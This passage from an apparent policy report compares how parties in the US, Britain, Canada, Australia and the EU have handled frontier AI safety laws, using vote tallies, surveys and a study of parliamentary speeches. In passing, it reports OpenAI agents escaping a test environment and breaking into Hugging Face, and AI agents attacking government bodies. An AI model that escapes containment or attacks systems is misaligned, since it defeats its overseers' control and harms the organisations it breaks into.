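That outburst came during the most serious attempt so far to pass a federal AI safety law. Early in September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described how the warnings prompted new cross-party efforts and revived old ones. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so they usually need support from both parties.

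By the middle of the month, members had at least these proposals to choose from:

| Main sponsors | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI and assess risks, including loss of control |
| Senators John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
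| Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
| Representatives Nathaniel Moran (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (I) and Representative Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |

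Only the last of these, the most drastic, lacks a Republican sponsor. But a list of sponsors is weak evidence of support, because one member from the other party is enough to make a bill "bipartisan". The Obernolte–Trahan plan shows how little bipartisan sponsorship can mean. When the two published a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The preemption of state laws put off a number of Democrats. Among Republicans, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, the Miami Herald reported.

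The Senate talks looked more promising because Thune was the majority leader and Cruz, who had joined them, chaired the committee in charge. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes over how far the bill should go. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to give the government power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

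Each side had reason to dislike part of that package. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak, and demanded independent testing. Republicans wanted industry to have a large role in writing any standard. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not think any proposal was ready for a vote.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and should slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. Basu traces the same argument to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Some of the president's allies in venture capital went further and saw the safety warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to get rules that suited them. This is one of the triggers that Jacobson and colleagues describe, because a group that one party distrusts was asking for the law.

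Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. On the same day, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found a broader willingness to regulate but no quick path to a law. At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was frustrating that the two sides still did not agree on the text.

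Trump's hostility explains only part of this failure. It gave Republicans little reason to make concessions, because he could veto the result. But the negotiators also described a disagreement over the contents of the bill, and they had little time because the House was about to leave for six weeks of campaigning. A deal might succeed if negotiators had six months instead of three weeks and no election was approaching.

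Another attempt ended around the start of October, when a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while the Senate passed two of his other bills (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator can block a bill brought up for passage by unanimous consent, so the objection doesn't show how many Republicans opposed the bill.

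### After the midterms

Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on January 3, 2027, were slow to make AI their issue. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025) noted that they did little to restrain AI when they last controlled Congress, and that their midterm message was at first about workers and economic inequality. This fits the idea that parties find it easier to warn about AI once they are out of office.

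By November 2026 safety had become a higher priority. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that Democrats had a two-year "audition" and should focus on affordability, accountability and AI safety. The letter, published by his office (2026), proposes outside evaluation of AI systems, measures against cyber and biological risks, and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. It also recommends a special Senate committee on AI, partly to help position Democrats as the party Americans trust, which makes the letter an unusually open attempt to gain issue ownership.

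The letter also combines several subjects that this report treats separately. Its case for "AI safety" starts with young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water, and turns to catastrophic incidents only after that. This is good coalition politics, because electricity bills concern many more voters than recursive self-improvement does. But it ties frontier safety to economic disputes in which the parties already have fixed positions, and a Republican who would accept model testing may object to the rest.

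Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, one of the two candidates for Senate majority leader, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers. His plan starts with existing bipartisan bills and a joint committee of both parties, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Democratic senators chose Chuck Schumer instead (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Just after the election, Schumer had named consumers' energy costs as a priority, which is a data-center issue rather than a safety one. Trahan will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

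Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required for most bills, and eleven to reach the 67 required to override a veto if every senator votes. Democrats could instead add AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, which are harder for a president to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a law was much more likely than people think, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

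Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the inquiries Democrats have announced in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, with categories for AI companies, Nvidia, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Hearings may reveal useful facts about safety practices. They will also put the administration's friends in industry under oath before Democratic chairs, so the public argument about AI could become more partisan in 2027 even if the two parties' views on testing don't change.

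### What happened earlier in the states

The difference over compulsion is older than the second Trump administration, and older than ChatGPT. The best evidence for this is the study by Jacobson and colleagues, who emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states. Some of their answers, by party:

| View of state legislators, 2021–22 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
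|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits when police use AI | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous vehicles | 28 | 31 | −3 |

Legislators of both parties worried about AI in general, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, but the parties disagreed about how to do it. Most Republicans wanted either less formal oversight (53 percent) or self-regulation by industry (8 percent), and they were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's AI expertise. Johnson's and Cantwell's positions in September 2026 were consistent with these results.

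The response rate was just under 2 percent, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are presumably more interested in it than those who don't. The sample is also too small to show that the parties agree. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the 95 percent margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 17 points, compared with roughly 7 in the national polls. The gaps of 6 and 9 points could therefore reflect a real difference or none, but the gaps of around 30 points are too large to be chance.

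In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and more consistently in both years, but Republicans moved toward majority support between the two surveys. Local Republican officials were therefore becoming more favorable to AI regulation as late as 2023, so the national party's turn against it can't have been the end of a long trend among its officeholders.

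In the state bills that Jacobson and colleagues followed through hearings and floor votes, each of their four triggers shows up at least once.

In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho sponsored a bill to regulate software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that such tools were free of bias, and the committee argued about whether racial bias existed at all. The sponsor then recast the problem as secrecy instead of bias, dropped the requirement for proof, and asked only that the public be able to inspect the tools. The legislature passed that version unanimously. The bill had help from a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail. An industry that AI threatens can bring Republicans to support regulation.

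Illinois shows how the choice of policy tool affects party support. In 2019, legislators of both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI reviews their video interviews and to get their consent. A 2021 amendment also required certain employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. It contained no penalties, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

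Colorado offers the closest thing to a comparison, because it passed two AI laws a year apart with very different votes. The 2021 law required insurers that set prices with AI to test their own systems and report the results. It had no enforcement and passed on a party-line vote. The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group to write lasting ones. It was tougher, yet a number of Republicans voted for it, including some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

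The two bills differed in several ways. Debate on the insurance bill centered on racial discrimination, which was only one of several worries about facial recognition. The insurance bill also divided witnesses in a way familiar to American legislators. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents opposed it or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified. On facial recognition, six academics spoke or wrote in favor of the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from an industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying. The parties had also long fought over insurance regulation, whereas the facial recognition bill covered both police and schools, which made it harder to treat as a crime issue.

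Since all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the pair which difference mattered most. But the pair is evidence against the common assumption that Republicans oppose AI rules in proportion to how strict they are. The study's survey suggests that strictness matters on average, but in Colorado a bill's associations seem to have mattered more.

The researchers studied only enacted laws, four of the five they found, and so left out bills that died because the parties deadlocked. AI lawmaking therefore probably looks more harmonious in their study than it was. Colorado's insurance bill could pass on party lines because Democrats controlled the legislature, but a similar vote in the United States Senate would have fallen short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The researchers also warn that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted mild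 rules to head off stronger ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step toward stronger ones. On that view, the early bipartisanship was partly a result of how modest the proposals were.

Frontier AI has since lost most of the advantages that facial recognition had in Colorado. Its developers are no longer isolated newcomers, and some now finance super PACs. The rules under discussion would cost far more than notifying job applicants.

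### Frontier laws in the states

State legislatures have held recorded votes on frontier AI safety, which Congress has avoided. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them answerable in court for failures. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies on transparency. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and that the law immediately became a target in Washington. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes.

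| Bill | Vote | Yes–no | Republican seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Senate, first passage, May 2024 | 32–1 | 8 of 40 |
| California SB 1047 | Senate, final passage, August 2024 | 30–9 | 9 of 40 |
| California SB 53 | Senate, final passage, September 2025 | 29–8 | 10 of 40 |
| New York RAISE Act | Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | 22 of 63 |
| New York RAISE Act | Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22 | 47 of 150 |
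| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Senate, May 2025 | 31–0 | 20 of 31 |

These totals don't break votes down by party, but seat counts limit how the parties could have voted. Democrats held 41 seats in the New York Senate, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans must have voted for the RAISE Act. In the Assembly, at least 16 of the 47 Republicans did. California's totals look more partisan. The nine votes against SB 1047 on final passage equal the number of Republican senators, and SB 53 drew one fewer. Yet only one senator had voted against SB 1047 three months earlier, before the bill became the subject of a national fight in which most of the large AI companies opposed it.

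Some of the loudest opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who now hopes to chair the House Science Committee and promises "responsible regulations". Prominent Democrats took the position that Republicans in Washington hold today when, in 2024, a bill would have bound companies in their own state. This fits the host-country explanation better than a purely partisan one.

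Texas's unanimous vote is weaker evidence of Republican support for AI safety policy than it seems, because the law doesn't make frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. It forbids building AI systems with the intention of, for example, encouraging self-harm or crime. The vote does show that legislators in a state under full Republican control don't object in principle to regulating AI. According to The New Republic, West Virginia, another Republican-led state, also passed an AI law in 2025.

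### The president and his party

The record contains some evidence for each of three interpretations of the polarization: a split between the parties, a split among Republicans, or one man's position that his party follows.

Republican dissent is real but scattered. Hawley wants a law under which the Energy Department would test models because, he told Roll Call, the administration now does some of this only informally. He has also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill to let people sue when AI products harm them. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) attacked that bill as a setback for American AI. In 2026 Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium in 2025, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, but he wanted industry to devise its own rules before Congress put some of them into law. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan,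 said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had persuaded him of the need to slow down. Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who had campaigned for an independent AI regulator.

These Republicans agree that the risks deserve attention but on little else, and they have not formed a safety faction with a common bill. At most 17 of the 118 Republicans in the NOTUS count were critical of AI, and some of them were probably thinking of children's chatbots or data centers rather than frontier models.

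Republicans did not always follow Trump. They did not give him preemption, and Thune and Cruz continued their talks after he called the subject a hoax. But no Republican leader brought a safety bill to a vote against his wishes, and Johnson's arguments closely matched the White House's. Trump seems to have more influence over which bills reach the floor than over what individual members say or draft. That would also explain why Congress has produced many bipartisan bills but held few votes on them.

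On balance, the parties already disagreed about binding rules before Trump returned to office, which made any law hard to negotiate but still possible. His opposition then led to a stalemate. It is unclear how much of the current Republican position would outlast him, because members who expect a veto have little reason to reveal what they would otherwise accept.

From January, Schumer rather than Thune will decide which bills reach the Senate floor. A recorded vote on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be especially informative, since its Republican sponsor has asked for one and the bill contains little besides testing. If only Hawley and two or three other Republicans joined the Democrats, the split would look partisan. If eleven or more Republicans did so despite a veto threat, the vote would show that the president's position had hidden a good deal of agreement between the parties.

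## What speeches, votes and reports show in other parliaments

British parties have not split over frontier AI as the American parties have, but they have had very little to vote on. In 2024 they disagreed about whether to pass a law, and that disagreement narrowed mainly because Labour won the election and then didn't introduce the bill it had promised. In speeches from other countries, parties divide along left–right lines over what AI will do to jobs, so a parliamentary system doesn't by itself keep parties from disagreeing about AI.

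### Speeches about AI and work

The largest body of evidence from outside Congress is Chueri and Törnberg's collection of speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. It covers 33 legislatures, including the US Congress and those of other presidential countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Chile, so its averages don't describe parliamentary democracies alone.

The researchers searched 1,514,950 speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, which returned 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to process these speeches in their original languages and pick out those that connected AI to work. This left 5,317 speeches, or about one in every 285 of the total. They also used the model to classify each speech by whether the speaker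 described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted done: regulation or restriction, investment and adoption, training, or compensation for people who lose out. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party family, although the text of a speech often reveals it.

To check the model, a human coder labeled 538 speeches, and the two agreed in 97.8 percent of cases on whether a speech was about AI and work. On threat and opportunity, the model's F1 score was 0.89. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a coder adds a wrong label and when it misses a right one.) A second person labeled 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen largely because they were difficult, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent. Errors of this size could blur small differences between parties, but they are unlikely to have produced differences as large as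 these:

| Party family | How speakers described AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation or restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Investment and adoption |

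The percentages overlap because one speech can mention both a threat and an opportunity. Radical-right speakers sound much like mainstream conservatives on AI, talking about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Their place in the table is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

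These are averages across countries, and the way the researchers calculated them limits their use here. For each party in each country and year, they modeled the probability p that a speech contains, say, a threat:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

The country term allows Spanish politicians to be gloomier than German ones, whatever their party. The party-family term moves every conservative party up or down by the same amount in every country. The model therefore estimates a single typical gap between conservatives and social democrats for all 33 countries. It can't show whether that gap is wider in the United States than in Britain, which we would need to know to explain the American split. The study's country profiles can't show this either, because they pool all the parties in a country. American, Canadian and German speeches all lean strongly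 toward opportunity, but countries with the same average can have very different gaps between their parties.

A more basic limitation is that the speeches are about work rather than safety. The search also returned 14,094 speeches that the researchers excluded because they were not about work, and these probably include much of what members of these legislatures said about frontier AI. The researchers plan to release their data, so somebody could sort those speeches by party in the same way.

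The collection also leaves out upper houses and committees. In Britain, that is where politicians have done much of their arguing about AI safety.

### Parties in and out of office

In the comparison described earlier, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were friendlier to AI than opposition parties, which more often favored regulating or restricting it. The two groups differed little on training. Governments are held responsible for economic growth, run public services that could use AI, and usually have a national AI strategy to defend.

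The comparison shows that conservative parties in office tend to sound more optimistic than those out of office, but it does not isolate changes within a single party. Testing whether a party's tone changes when it wins office requires following particular parties through a change of government.

Labour's record on an AI safety law seems to fit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), recounts that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, Labour made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative program, but it never introduced such a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but as of mid-October they had not used it.

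Being in office may not be the only reason for Labour's retreat. Donald Trump returned to the White House six months after Labour won, and Britain then moved closer to American priorities. Labour's tone changed again in the autumn of 2026, while it was still in government, when Andy Burnham began warning publicly that AI could outrun human control. If being in office were enough to make a party relaxed about AI, he would have been unlikely to give that warning.

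### What the British parties promised in 2024

The other 2024 manifestos differed along left–right lines on legislation. The Conservatives proposed no new AI law, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* noted. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering all sectors, according to *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto* by Slaughter and May, another law firm. Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar* grouped Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens as parties that stressed careful regulation, especially of frontier AI, and contrasted them with the "light touch" Conservatives. Reform UK, the populist party to the Conservatives' right, did not mention AI in its manifesto.

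The British right was content with voluntary arrangements, while the parties to its left wanted a law. This looks much like the American disagreement over compulsion.

One difference from the United States is that in Britain a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had made AI safety his own cause. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* found that the Conservatives offered voters both looser rules for innovation and global leadership in AI safety. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that Sunak's government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to seize opportunities and tackle nearer risks. The first big federal measure in the United States was a Democratic president's order, which Republicans could promise to repeal, whereas British Conservatives who want to attack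 AI safety policy have to attack something their own party started.

### An institute that outlasted two prime ministers

The clearest sign of agreement is the survival of Sunak's safety institute, now the AI Security Institute. Labour inherited it in July 2024 and could have closed or repurposed it, much as Trump revoked Joe Biden's order, but Keir Starmer's government kept it. When Burnham took over in July 2026, his administration disbanded the science and technology department that housed the institute, but the institute survived. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes the questions peers raised about the department's closure.

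The AI institute that Rishi Sunak created in Britain now has more than 100 technical specialists. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on October 12 that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep the institute's access to models before release, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). On November 30, Andy Burnham told a Commons committee that Sunak deserved credit for creating the institute, which Burnham called a global asset (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Trump seems very unlikely to credit Biden for anything similar.

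But a party gives up very little by supporting the institute, which cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. Companies give it access voluntarily. The American parties mainly disagree over whether companies should have to cooperate, and the institute's history is weak evidence of how British parties would answer that question.

### The pressure for a law in 2026

That question came up in Westminster in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies have to report after such an incident. Members of the House of Lords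 wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026) covered this demand in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, from the point of view of firms worried about dependence on foreign technology.

Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, went much further. On September 8 he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party (SNP) politicians among the signatories, including the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

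A ban on superintelligence was the only major proposal in Congress with no Republican sponsor, which makes Conservative support for a similar bill in Britain notable. But this support is limited evidence. The signatories are only about one in twenty members of the two houses, and they are hardly a random sample, since the campaign group ControlAI published the letter. Many sit in the Lords, where nobody has to face voters, and signing a letter is much easier than voting against one's party.

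The government refused to support the bill. Narayan said he would not do "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the training itself is not banned. Around the same time, Narayan complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism" (Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026)).

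In a September 23 letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation but said the full range of interventions was still under consideration.

Most of the visible argument in Britain was between ministers and backbenchers, and several of the most insistent backbenchers belonged to the governing party. The nearest American equivalent would be Republican committee chairs publicly pressing a Republican administration to regulate. Josh Hawley does that, but few others have joined him.

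### A clause in the cyber bill

Ministers eventually asked for new powers through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already close to passing. The bill is mainly about protecting services such as health, energy and drinking water. On October 12, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting. The government tabled the amendment a week later, with detailed regulations and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

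Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if a power company uses an AI model, the clause could bring the model and its developer within the bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. Ministers would have broad discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its own models and penalize it if it refused. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. She also warns that British users could lose out, citing research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States.

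An American reader might expect a fight over such a clause. It would give a government of the left discretionary power over private companies, many of them American, and a conservative party could easily take up the complaint about delayed models. The clause could advance with little controversy partly because its setting let members support it as protection for hospitals and power stations without taking a position on superintelligence. Idaho legislators did something similar in 2019, when they passed a bill on risk-assessment software after its sponsor had stopped presenting it as a bill about racial bias.

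British division lists can be hard to interpret, as a vote on November 24 shows. The Commons was considering changes from the Lords, and MPs voted on an amendment to Lords Amendment 33. Conservatives voted 86 to 0 for it, and MPs listed simply as Labour voted 275 to 0 against (Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026)). On the scale of the earlier example, the parties were 100 points apart, which is more polarized than almost anything in Congress. But the division list doesn't give the amendment's subject, most of the bill has nothing to do with frontier AI, and party-line votes are routine in the Commons. No Liberal Democrat, Reform or SNP member voted, perhaps because the result was never in doubt.

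### The committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the most detailed British case for binding rules. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it isn't a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before its release nor action when the state and a company disagree about its safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the law. The measures it wanted included legal powers of access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop deployment and whistleblower protection. It also wanted controls on what companies do with models internally before releasing them.

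As a whole, this goes well beyond the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate, which would set up a federal testing program. A legal power to stop deployment is the kind of provision that caused trouble in the Senate talks in September.

The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Labour has enough seats to adopt a report over the other parties' objections, so the report does not by itself show cross-party agreement on compulsion. It is better evidence that Labour backbenchers want their own government to legislate than that Conservatives would help them.

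Burnham took up some of it twelve days later. He proposed four principles: humans must keep control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve good ends. He told the committee, in the exchange that Byrne published, that the experts might even work inside the companies. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and did not announce a bill.

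### Where the British parties stand

As of December 2026, the parties' positions on frontier AI were roughly as follows. The seat numbers come from Ayes and Noes.

| Party | Commons seats | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (including Labour and Co-operative) | 405 | Keep the institute's voluntary testing, take some powers through the cyber bill, and seek international rules. Opposes Sobel's ban. |
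| Conservative | 118 | Founded the institute. Proposed no new AI law in 2024, though some members want one. |
| Liberal Democrat | 71 | Wanted a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors in 2024. |
| Reform UK | 8 | Did not mention AI in its 2024 manifesto. |
| SNP | 8 | Some of its politicians support a ban on superintelligence. |
| Green | 5 | Stressed careful regulation in 2024, with particular concern for working life. |

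Only the Labour row describes a policy that party leaders set out in late 2026. The opposition's clearest collective statements date from an election held before AI agents were breaking out of test environments, and individual members' views are a poor guide to what their leaders would do now. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate in June 2026 by calling for an AI bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But he had introduced his own AI bill in 2023, when his party was in government and did not want one, so his speech is weak evidence of the Conservative leadership's position.

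The Conservatives' position is the most important unknown. If they stick to their 2024 view, Britain already has a mild version of the American disagreement but has not had to act on it. The title of Politics Home's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), published on December 4, suggests that political journalists were beginning to look for party lines but did not yet regard them as settled.

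### Canada and Australia

Canada came closer to a general AI law than Britain has. Its Liberal government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. The act dealt mainly with high-impact uses of AI rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. It died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before a final vote. Speeches about work suggest some difference between the parties. In two of Chueri and Törnberg's examples, a Liberal argued in 2025 that public investment in AI would create high-value jobs, while a member of the left-wing New Democratic Party warned that AI could replace workers and linked this to unemployment insurance. Neither speech helps predict whether the Conservatives, Canada's main opposition party, would resist mandatory tests of frontier models.

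Australia's Labor government has a record somewhat like British Labour's. In 2024 it consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but its national AI plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new safety institute. But Chueri and Törnberg cite a 2026 speech in which a Labor member connected AI with risks to jobs or creative work and called for tighter limits. As Breese noted, AI agents from American companies reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada in 2026, which gives opposition parties in each country an obvious opening to criticize the government. Neither country's parliament appears to have held a final vote on a frontier AI safety law, so we can't use roll calls to measure how far the parties differ.

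### Agreement, or nothing to divide over?

Much of Britain's debate has taken place in settings that were unlikely to reveal a party split. In December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Commons debate on AI safety in a forum whose rules allow no votes on the topic being debated (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Sobel introduced his bill under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The government's own clause was part of a bill about something else. None of this required the leaders of the opposition parties to say whether they would force a company to submit a model for testing.

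Still, the missing bill can't be the whole explanation, because Congress didn't vote on a standalone frontier AI bill before the 2026 midterms either, and American politicians still divided. A series of concrete proposals and decisions had made them take sides. Biden's order imposed a legal duty to report, California's SB 1047 would have exposed the largest developers to lawsuits, and the moratorium would have overridden state laws. Nothing comparable happened in Britain between the founding of the institute in 2023 and the autumn of 2026. A better explanation is therefore that parties divide when they face a specific proposal to compel companies, whether or not it reaches a vote.

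The European Union provides a partial test of that version. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. A majority of that size needed votes from parties of both left and right, so a binding law on frontier AI does not automatically split a legislature along party lines. The vote is limited evidence, however, because the act also covers facial recognition, hiring software and many other uses, and members were not voting on frontier safety alone. In addition, few of the leading developers are European, and the European Parliament does not have a government and an opposition as the House of Commons does.

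British opinion could divide along left–right lines if leaders wanted it to. NatCen, a British research institute, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to feel that AI's benefits outweigh their concerns across a range of uses. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* described figures across Westminster as divided over whether to speed up adoption or deal with worries about jobs, misinformation and privacy. It also quoted Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, as saying that AI "is not about the left and the right". He was arguing that democracies must embrace the technology or fall behind authoritarian states. Many Republicans make a similar argument against regulation.

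Britain also has a second debate about AI, which fits existing party disputes more easily. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for immediate government action, but mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy when an AI system harms them. If a future bill combined those concerns with tests for catastrophic risk, a Conservative who accepted the tests could still vote against the bill.

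British parties seem to agree that the state should examine frontier models, since this policy has lasted through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. It is unknown whether they also agree on imposing binding duties on developers, and the 2024 manifestos give reason to doubt it. The regulations due to follow the cyber clause may provide the first real evidence, because Conservative leaders will have to decide whether to accept such duties or oppose them as a burden on British business.

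## What comparing systems of government shows

The American system of government helps explain why federal AI safety policy changes so abruptly and publicly, but not why the parties disagree about it. South Korea and Taiwan also have elected presidents, and both passed AI laws without a fight over safety. A British government can reverse its predecessor's policy more easily than an American president can, but Labour kept the AI safety institute it inherited.

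Comparing the United States with Britain mixes many differences, as Tsebelis warned in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). The United States also has primaries and two closely matched parties, and neither follows from having a president. Each of these differences could affect AI policy separately, and some push in opposite directions.

### Veto players

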